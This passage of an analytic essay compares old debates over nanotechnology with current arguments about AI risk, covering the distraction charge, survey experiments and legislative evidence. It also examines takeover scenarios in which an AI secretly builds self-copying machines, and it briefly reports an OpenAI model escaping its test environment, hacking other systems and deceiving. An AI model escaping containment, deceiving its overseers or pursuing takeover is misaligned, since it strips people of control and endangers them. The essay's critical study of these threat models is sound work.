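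Nordmann complained that such arguments make a remote possibility look like a forecast. He also thought they waste ethical concern, which he called "a scarce resource". He wrote that while ethicists discussed molecular manufacturing, they overlooked ordinary new materials, although few twentieth-century inventions had mattered more than plastics.

Nordmann was right about the logic, but his examples of forecasts to distrust have held up unevenly. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought no existing trend led to such speeds. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The workshop was too optimistic,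 though not absurdly so, and Nordmann was right that the implants would not read thoughts, since they pick up signals for moving the mouth. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking people in 2006 to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years, a possibility that now looks worth their concern.

Nordmann suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by asking whether it underlies research that somebody is already funding. Molecular manufacturing largely failed this test in 2007, but advanced AI passes it because some of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build it. One can therefore accept Nordmann's argument about nanofactories and reject the same argument about AI. The drawback of his test is that ethicists who relied on it would ignore any danger that funders had ignored.

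The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a rule against speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would do most to protect or produce what is valuable, even if it is not the most likely or the nearest problem. A terrible enough outcome may deserve preparation even if it is unlikely.

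Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particle already on sale will kill 1,000 people and that a future machine has one chance in 10,000 of killing 100 million. The machine's expected death toll is 10,000, ten times the particle's. But if the machine's chance is one in ten million, its expected toll falls to 10. Roache's principle is sound, but applying it to nanofactories required a probability that nobody could estimate within a factor of a thousand. The choice between the two dangers also depends on what an extra year of work would achieve, and a toxicologist could test the particle on mice, while an ethicist had no nanofactory to examine.

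In 2003, three bioethicists in Toronto warned that ethics was lagging behind the science of nanotechnology. Over the next six years, ethicists founded a journal, filled at least ten books and wrote more than 100 papers and reports. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) thought too much of this work concerned distant possibilities such as mind-reading implants. Few nanoethicists discussed deep-brain stimulation, which doctors already used to treat Parkinson's disease and which could alter a patient's mood or even personality.

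This is a fair criticism of a small academic field. But Nordmann and Rip gave two examples and did not count how many papers dealt with the present and the future respectively. They also could not show that philosophers who enjoyed writing about mind-reading would otherwise have written about tremors. Grunwald, who also wrote on the ethics of nanotechnology, suggested a sensible compromise in which philosophers may explore speculative futures as long as nobody mistakes the result for applied ethics.

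### Toxic particles and the call for a moratorium

Toxicity was the most pressing of the ordinary dangers. Halving a particle's diameter doubles its surface area per gram. Particles react with the body at their surface, so a substance that is harmless as a coarse powder may be harmful as a very fine one. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues put carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos.

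Five years before that, in January 2003, the ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation based in Winnipeg, had published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report, and called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research while scientists agreed on safety procedures. Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, explained that the group was concerned about toxic materials and had set grey goo aside. It did have an exotic danger of its own, "green goo", which would come from living material instead of machines. The group's director, Pat Mooney, understood the value of a catchy name. He had earlier called Monsanto's method of making seeds sterile "terminator", and the public outcry led the company to drop its plans to sell it.

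Scientists disagreed about how to respond. Smalley did not think nanomaterials called for special vigilance. Mihail Roco, who directed the American programme, thought it too early to discuss speculative risks. Vicki Colvin, who ran a centre for environmental nanotechnology at Smalley's university, dismissed both kinds of goo but accepted that the campaigners had raised valid concerns about materials. She wanted toxicology to receive about 10 per cent of nanotechnology spending, or about £48 million of that year's American budget. According to Phillips, it then received a negligible amount.

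Governments rejected the moratorium, but research and regulation gradually increased. The American programme spent about $35 million on health, safety and the environment in 2005 and just over $100 million in 2012. That spending rose from 3 per cent of its budget to between 5 and 6 per cent, a little over half of what Colvin had wanted. Since 2013 European law has required cosmetics companies to label nanoscale ingredients, and since 2020 it has required chemical companies to supply specific safety data on nanoscale forms of their products.

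The grey goo scare may have slightly delayed work on toxicology. Some scientists did not want to lend credibility to the wilder stories by answering them, and a few may have avoided the reasonable questions too. But hardly anybody was funding research on grey goo, so the scare cannot have taken much money from toxicology.

There is better evidence that the scare drew attention to present dangers than that it distracted from them. The British government asked its two academies for a review in June 2003, two months after the headlines about Prince Charles and grey goo. The academies gave much more space to nanoparticles than to molecular manufacturing, and they wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals. In Washington, Colvin testified about ordinary risks at the same April 2003 hearing where Peterson spoke about molecular manufacturing.

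The timing does not prove that one caused the other, because officials also feared a repeat of the public revolt against genetically modified food, which was probably the stronger motive. The Toronto bioethicists argued that more work on ethics was the only way to avoid a moratorium. That argument rests on fear of campaigners and does not depend on any view about replicators. Still, fear of grey goo made a revolt seem more likely, so it probably helped to fund research on unrelated dangers.

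Nordmann's complaint applies better to public engagement. In 2008 researchers in the United States asked 74 citizens at six sites to spend several weeks considering nanotechnology, and chose to focus on human enhancement, the subject he thought most distracting. Volunteers have limited time, and these volunteers spent theirs on enhancement rather than on present concerns such as the particles in sunscreen.

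### The same charge against AI

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In this debate, an existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell made similar complaints, as did Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs.

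Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument so that they could examine its parts. In their version, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
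- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

If all this happens, the argument continues, it distracts people from the harm that AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues doubted both the effects and the causes. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries had also dominated debates, but usually by playing dangers down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes. Uuk had a stake in the answer, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Clegg had one too, and his complaint does not fit well with some critics' view that talk of extinction mainly serves technology companies.

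The criticism continues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which presents the fear of extinction as ideology that distracts people from surveillance, concentrated power and a financial bubble. It sorts dangers into documented ones that need immediate action and speculative ones that belong to science fiction. But its documented dangers include more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast.

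Distant dangers can also become present ones. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on American focus groups. It classed one case, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, as an emerging problem, between current and future ones. In 2023 many critics would have called this speculative. Anyone who wants to prioritize present dangers therefore has to keep reassessing which dangers those are.

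### An experiment on public concern

Experimenters can test whether frightening stories about the future make people care less about the present. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

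Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The experimenters had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

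The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks. An adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing each separately at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false positives even if no headline had any effect.

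| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
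| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first study, people who read about extinction also became slightly more worried about immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

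One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not replicate this result. Working back from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 gives a probable range for the true effect there, from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A large drop in concern is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

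The paper also tests a mild version of the charge. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics were worried about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate two dangers equally high, whereas a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes by impact, which is closer to a real choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

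In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiment as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In economics, complements are goods that people buy together, like bread and butter, and substitutes are goods that replace each other. The experiment gives some support to the idea that public concerns about AI are complements, but it did not study money or laws.

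Later work has mostly been about how to get people to act instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern about AI. They thought that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to emerging ones, and ending with catastrophe. Focus groups are poor evidence of the size of an effect. But if the advice is right, talking about present dangers helps campaigners interest people in distant ones, and the two do not compete for attention.

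### Research money and legislators' time

The sums involved in AI are large enough that work on distant and present dangers could plausibly compete for money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of a central argument for existential risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million. But that shows a loss to work on bias or privacy only if some of the money would otherwise have gone there, and a donor who fears extinction may have no interest in either. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that organisations working on AI ethics had continued to receive funding. A collapse in their funding therefore seems unlikely, though they might have grown faster without the competition.

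Public money is a clearer case, because an agency with a fixed budget has to choose which dangers to work on. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. This partly supports the critics, but the government was giving priority to crime and national security, including cyberattacks and child abuse images, and many of those dangers are already present.

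The best evidence about legislators comes from the American states. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports that state committees on AI had published and compared the dangers in them with those in 65 documents from the research literature.

| Danger | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
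| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | None |

The committees discussed bias and misinformation about as often as researchers did, but ignored runaway AI. If fear of runaway AI had crowded out other subjects, it should at least have appeared in the reports. The comparison has limits, since most of the reports came out in 2023 and 2024 and their authors were often looking for ways to use AI in state government.

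They emphasised benefits instead. In nearly every sector, from health to farming, they gave more space to what AI might improve than to what it might damage, and for farming they mentioned no dangers at all. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found something similar in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses spoke of curing cancer and slowing climate change, and senators repeated these hopes without the qualifications. Leach concluded that the promises pushed present harms aside. Present harms did get some attention, since two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. Still, the finding suggests that critics may have been wrong to blame speculation about dangers rather than speculation about benefits. Nordmann had objected to both kinds.

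National governments have paid more attention to human extinction than the states have, most obviously at the British summit on AI safety in 2023. But that October President Biden also issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human survival exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from nearer threats. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, still treats how such fears affect funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. That is reasonable, because nobody has compared similar legislatures that heard different amounts about extinction.

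A short, blunt warning may also work on legislators but fail with the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. The post advises against opening with extinction with voters.

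### What Maynard and Dudley recommended

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who compared nanotechnology and AI in 2023, did not think people had to choose between distant and present dangers. In their account for The Conversation, worries about grey goo existed alongside practical work on health, the environment and regulation. They drew their lesson from who took part, crediting the National Nanotechnology Initiative with bringing in teachers, activists and social scientists as well as engineers, and noting that the Act of 2003 had written this into law. They complained that, on AI, the White House was consulting chief executives and the Senate preferred technical experts.

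Later evidence supports the complaint, since Leach found that people from the technology industry dominated the Senate's hearings. It is harder to say whether nanotechnology prospered because of wider consultation. Maynard had helped to lead that work, so he was partly judging his own efforts, and we can't know what would have happened without it. Most nanotechnology products were also things like faster chips and better coatings, which few people would have opposed anyway. Consultation also did not satisfy everyone, as extremists carried out a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers.

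Maynard and Dudley warned that leaving people out would threaten AI's long-term success. Migineishvili and colleagues cite surveys showing that most people are more worried than hopeful about AI's effect on everyday life. Investors still put about $100 billion into American AI companies in 2024.

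## What part does nanotechnology play in arguments for AI risk?

Several of the people who first studied AI risk had earlier expected molecular nanotechnology to transform the world, and they often used it to explain how a computer program could overpower humanity. Only a few versions of the argument for AI risk depend on something like Drexler's machines, chiefly the one in which an AI kills everyone without warning and then carries on without us. Some critics nevertheless dismiss the whole argument because the nanotechnology example is weak.

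### The same people

The overlap goes back to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped technology would free people from human limits and discussed Drexler's ideas on the mailing list of a group called the Extropians. Participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Foresight Institute, where Joy discussed the institute's guidelines in 2000, was another meeting place.

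In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and wrote that Drexler had been giving 2015 as a rough date. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who simulates nanoscale materials for a living, quotes the passage in the investigation *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

Drexler moved in the other direction, from nanotechnology to AI, though AI was not new to him. In his conference talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee. He became a senior research fellow at Bostrom's institute and now studies the geopolitics of AI at RAND Europe, according to his *About the Author*. He has not given up nanotechnology, and *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024) reports that when he launched his design software in 2024, he called it "generative nanotechnology".

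This history explains why writers on AI chose nanotechnology as an example. It is not evidence against their argument, just as Smalley's interest in a research budget was not evidence against his chemistry. But people who learned about molecular machines from the same few books did not form their opinions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the machines are feasible.

### Drexler's view of AI

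AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, think people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it. Drexler also expects superhuman AI. In a report that shares its title with his talk, Drexler (2019) described it as a large collection of services, including the service of developing new services, rather than a single agent with its own plans. Agents would be one of many products. AI would speed up AI research, but the improvement would take place across many tools and laboratories instead of inside one mind.

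He thought this would give people more ways to stay in charge. They could confine each system to a limited task, use some systems to check others, and keep the strategic decisions for themselves. He used translation as his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe.

Drexler devoted a chapter to the risks of such a world, including that the services could empower bad actors and help someone build dangerous agents even though nobody would need them. He wrote that his approach would mitigate the problem of controlling such agents but not solve it.

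This resembles his case for nanofactories over free-roaming assemblers. In both cases he proposed a productive system under outside control instead of an independent machine, but somebody might build the independent machine anyway. Nobody ever had a commercial use for a machine that consumes leaves, whereas companies are already selling AI agents, so the argument is weaker for AI.

Drexler wrote the 2019 report before the industry was built around large language models, which can do many tasks after one long training run. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he extended his model to them and described systems made up of several AIs. In May 2025, he advised in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, against betting the future on winning an AI arms race. He argued that so much about AI and its military uses is uncertain that rivals would be safer cooperating. In 2003, by contrast, he had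 warned Smalley about the danger of falling behind.

His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which brings together two years of articles, contains the shortest statement of his position: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He expects the prospect of abundance to change what countries could gain from conflict, and he expects new forms of transparency to let them verify agreements.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay, finds a "deep rejection of anthropomorphism" behind all this. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy asked why anyone should trust Drexler, given his poor record of long-term prediction. Another replied that in 1986 he had correctly forecast a global hypertext system within a decade, and that he now almost never gives dates. That seems a fair defence of reading him on what is possible, but it doesn't help predict which kind of AI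 people will build.

### Why an AI would need molecular machines

An AI in a data centre depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. If it harmed them, it would soon stop working unless it could get these things another way. It could try to take over ordinary industry, but that would be slow and people would notice. Drexler's machines would remove this difficulty, because a sample too small to see could copy itself from common materials and then build whatever the AI had designed.

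Yudkowsky has told versions of this story for well over a decade. In an early one, a superintelligence learns to predict how proteins fold and uses proteins to make the first of several generations of tools (quoted in a comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong copy of titotal's post). This is the route from Drexler's 1981 paper, with an AI in place of the human researchers. Yudkowsky later called the final product "diamondoid bacteria".

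He and Soares give the fullest defence of the idea on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reasoning in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* has four steps:

1. Cells already contain programmable factories, and algae copy themselves in less than a day using sunlight.
2. Evolution is a poor designer. It keeps only those changes that help at once, and it builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.
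3. Engineers should therefore be able to do much better than cells, and the calculations of Drexler and Freitas give some idea of how much.
4. Working out how to do it is mostly a matter of thinking, so a superintelligence could probably manage it.

The first step is sound, and the second mostly is. A good example of bad design is the giraffe's nerve that runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart, and back up to the throat. Evolution could not reroute the nerve, so it grew longer as the neck did.

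For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design in which Freitas replaced the red blood cell with a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or sapphire-like material. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a red blood cell. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail, but reply that engineers need only one design that works. They also treat *Nanosystems* as a lower bound on what technology can do, which the book cannot support because its safety margins cannot allow for an effect that Drexler left out.

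They also say little about the step from wet machinery to dry. They call it "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce devices that place single atoms, and point out that proteins already help to make bone and wood. But cells make both materials in water, from molecules that drift into place, so these examples don't show that proteins could build the stiff, dry machinery Drexler wanted. Jones had asked Drexler's supporters to fill in that step twenty years earlier.

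### What titotal found

In September 2023 titotal tried to find out what diamondoid bacteria were. No scientific paper used the phrase, and the earliest use titotal found was a tweet from September 2021, so Yudkowsky had apparently made it up. The nearest real research was by the Nanofactory Collaboration, which had once hoped to assemble structures in parallel by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. titotal read some of its papers and wrote to Moriarty, whose team was the only one in the collaboration to do experiments.

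The papers seemed competent to titotal, but they revealed problems as well as promise. If two of the carbon-carrying tools met, they could fuse, or one could pull hydrogen off the other and be ruined. Moriarty described a more mundane obstacle, one that a theorist calculating the tool's chemistry would be unlikely to think of. His team had spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a microscope tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back.

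Moriarty wrote that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon," and titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

titotal's post was too pessimistic in calling this laboratory research "fairly dead". A commenter knew of at least two private companies still pursuing it, and CBN has since got similar reactions to work on silicon. Moriarty's main point still holds, because nobody has yet built a solid object this way.

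A more serious limitation is that titotal mostly considered the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes better AI, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario begins after one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the real question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years, and the two exchanged rough odds.

| Claim | titotal | Kokotajlo |
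|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory of diamond-like material is physically possible | 0–10% | about 80% |
| Something self-copying in any material could outdo existing microbes or other life | over 95% | 95% |
| A million superintelligences would build a powerful nanofactory within a few years | Probably not | about 50% |
| They would build it of diamond-like material | No figure | about 5% |

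Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 per cent figure, and said titotal was doing the same. The figures still show where they disagreed. Neither expected the first powerful nanofactory to be made of diamond, and both thought some improvement on biological life was possible. But titotal had no idea how large an improvement, while Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more capable and programmable, and they disagreed about how quickly anyone could build it.

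Yudkowsky joined the discussion that November, writing that he had mostly switched to the term "covalently bonded" because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build diamond lattices. (In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons.) The new term covers far more designs, so it is easier to defend, but it implies less about what the machines could do. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that stiffness was what would let diamond machines work with atomic precision. Without it, the result is closer to a cell, in which steps fail at random and much of the machinery exists to repair the damage.

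In a follow-up, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal pointed out that the new term also has a problem. A protein is already a covalently bonded chain, and only its folded shape depends on weaker forces. Enzymes also work partly because they are flexible. Yudkowsky answered that he was simplifying for a general audience, and that evolution cannot reach many designs open to an engineer. Both were right, but an engineer would still have to find the designs that are reachable in principle.

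*Grey goo is unlikely*, a chemical critique of the same scenario, repeats Smalley's 2003 argument that precise chemistry needs "something very much like an enzyme". CBN's tools have since undermined that argument.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

If titotal is right that the work needs decades of experiments, the remaining question is how much of that time a superintelligence could save. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difficulty themselves in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* A shopper spends two hours travelling to the shop and back on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car that is ten times faster than the horse reduces the trip from three hours to 1.2, because it does nothing about the hour in the shop. In general,

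new time = E + R/s

where E is the time spent on experiments, R is the time spent on everything else, and s is how many times faster the AI does everything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares think s could be 10,000 or more. At that speed, the length of the project depends almost entirely on E. To use invented shares as an example, if a tenth of titotal's 60 years consisted of unavoidable experiments, the project would take about six years, and if only a hundredth did, it would take about seven months.

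They reply that better thinking also reduces E. A clever researcher can get more from old data, run many tests at once, or build faster equipment. They cite Einstein, whose theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested it on starlight during an eclipse. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after its scientists improved their methods.

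The replies are reasonable, but they rely on favourable examples. Cutting two years from a fifteen-year plan is a modest improvement. Einstein could also make a lot of progress on his problem with a few equations and some old observations, whereas nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for a large group of atoms on a surface. A better mind might have predicted from existing data that CBN's carbon tool would often pull silicon out instead, but nobody knows how many such surprises it could foresee.

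titotal added that an AI working in secret would face a dilemma. If it employed people in laboratories, it would have to go at their pace. If it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build one first, which would probably take years. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" could build one in a year or two. But then, titotal asked, why would nobody in that nation give the plan away? An AI with enough control over people to prevent this would hardly need nanotechnology. This is the best point in the exchange, because the conditions that make the machines easiest to build are those in which the AI already has most of the power the machines are supposed to explain.

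Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular inventions would be for it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of greatly outperforming people at research. Epoch AI proposes that researchers estimate how long one precisely defined technology would take, given how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what robots they have. It knew of only one public study of this kind, on solar power. Until somebody does the same for nanofactories, there is little support for an estimate of either "a few years" or "many decades".

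### An example, a lower bound or a premise?

People were arguing about whether to mention nanotechnology before titotal's post. In *For FAI* ("friendly AI"), a LessWrong post, a contributor complained that stories about molecular machines set off "every crackpot alarm I have". The contributor thought superhuman AI was more likely than such machines and was nervous about showing colleagues anything that combined the two. A story that needs two uncertain inventions is less likely than a story that needs only one. If each invention has an even chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is one in four.

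The usual answer is that nanotechnology is only one example of what a superintelligence might do. If so, the multiplication does not apply, because an AI that fails to invent one technology can use another. But the example may still put people off. titotal found that the writer Émile Torres had cited diamondoid bacteria in calling AI risk "patently ridiculous". We don't know how many readers reacted that way, but a writer who can make the argument without the example has little reason to include it.

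Yudkowsky also called his scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and probably something better. This is a stronger claim than calling it an example, because we have to be confident that a lower bound is possible. If the diamond machines do not work, anyone defending the claim has to name another technology that does, or admit that the claim rests on a general belief in what intelligence can achieve.

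Commenters under titotal's post argued over how much such a failure should change anyone's mind. One imagined a passenger, Alice, who predicts that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer explains that the boilers are sound, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter argued that she may be right, but her listeners should trust her prediction a little less. Another replied that Alice's real theory was sabotage, and that blowing up the boilers was only one way a saboteur could sink the ship.

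A calculation with invented numbers shows when each is right. Suppose molecular manufacturing has an even chance of being available to a hostile AI and would guarantee its victory. Let q be the chance that it could win by other means. If the two are independent, its overall chance is

1 − 0.5 × (1 − q)

If q is 90 per cent, ruling out molecular manufacturing lowers the AI's chance only from 95 to 90 per cent. If q is 20 per cent, the chance falls from 60 to 20. Ruling it out therefore matters much more to someone who found nanotechnology the most convincing route than to someone who already has strong reasons to expect others. It should probably also lower q somewhat, because it would show that a problem can be harder to solve with intelligence than people expected.

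### What depends on it

According to a Lawfare review of the book, the argument that AI will cause human extinction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Nanotechnology is relevant mainly to the second question.

| Argument | If molecular manufacturing is infeasible |
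|---|---|
| An AI secretly builds tiny replicators, kills everyone at once and replaces human industry | Fails, unless some other small, fast, self-copying technology can do the same |
| An AI with a lead of a few months gains overwhelming military superiority | Weaker, and needs another decisive technology |
| An AI gains power over years through hacking, persuasion, robots and human helpers | Loses an illustration |
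| People cannot reliably give a superhuman AI the goals they intend | Untouched |
| People use AI to seize power or to make biological weapons | Untouched |
| Countries use AI to build nanofactories, which set off an arms race | Fails |

Commenters disagreed about the first of these. One, under the same LessWrong post, thought easy nanotechnology was a "load bearing" part of the story in which everyone dies without warning and the AI takes over unopposed, because without it the AI would have to maintain global supply chains. Another reader suggested that highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone instead. Bacteria might explain how people died, but not how the AI would keep making chips and generating electricity afterwards.

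Robots of ordinary size might do that more slowly. In the study that Epoch AI mentions, Damon Binder found that a solar power system built by abundant robot labour could double in weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares say Drexler's machines could double every hour. Growing a million times larger takes twenty doublings, which is less than a day at that rate but more than a year at three weeks each. Without molecular machines, an AI might still become independent of people, but people would have months to notice and resist.

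Yudkowsky and Soares leave molecular manufacturing out of the takeover scenario in their book. They write that their guess about it "isn't critical" to the argument, because a superintelligence could win without so large an advantage. That is true of the scenario, but they also say a superintelligence probably will have an overwhelming technological advantage, and nanotechnology is their main example of one. A reader who rejects the example can still accept the book's conclusion, but has less reason to expect a superintelligence to win quickly.

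The untouched arguments in the table do not mention molecular machines at any step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, treats AI takeover, takeover by the people who control AI, and new weapons such as drone swarms as separate problems, so removing nanofactories from the list of weapons would not affect the two takeover problems.

Drexler's more hopeful view also depends on molecular nanotechnology. In *The Platform* he expects that AI will eventually speed up every stage of making things, and he hopes the prospect of abundance will give rival countries less to fight over. Better robots and factories could supply some of that abundance, but they probably couldn't produce desktop machines that make almost anything from cheap chemicals. If such machines are impossible, countries may go on competing for the same scarce materials, with much more capable AI.

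## Which ways of arguing recur in disputes over AI risk?

People on both sides of disputes over AI risk argue much as Drexler and Smalley did about nanotechnology. They change definitions, claim more than an existence proof shows, declare things impossible, insist that the other side has the burden of proof, treat what is possible as if it were coming soon, and reject claims because of what would happen if the public believed them. But AI systems exist, so people can test some claims about them, which was rarely possible with assemblers.

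### Targets that move

Drexler replaced the assembler with the nanofactory while his critics were still attacking the assembler. Writers on AI have similar trouble with the "technological singularity", a supposed turning point after which machines or altered humans far surpass present minds. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalled that by 2009 his group could not judge the critics because nobody could tell which arguments they were attacking. Some writers used the term for superintelligent machines, which they usually saw as a threat, while others used it for people merging with machines, which they usually hoped for.

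"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is hardly clearer. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use it for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, but admit that they have no very precise definition in mind. A 2022 forecasting tournament avoided the problem by having forecasters predict whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. That question will have a definite answer, but it will depend on Bostrom's judgment as well as on what AI can do.

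People in these disputes also shift between different dangers. Swoboda and colleagues found that Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who fears a catastrophe, and Aidan Gomez, the head of an AI company, who thinks such fears are misplaced, both used several terms for extreme risks interchangeably. The differences matter when people compare numbers. One study described below counts only human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Another counts any event in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI killed a fifth of humanity within five years and civilization then recovered, the disaster would count only in the second study.

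Forecasters fix the definition before asking the question, which Drexler and Smalley never tried. Even people who dislike the definition then cannot quietly change it after the result is in. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human worker.

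### What the brain proves

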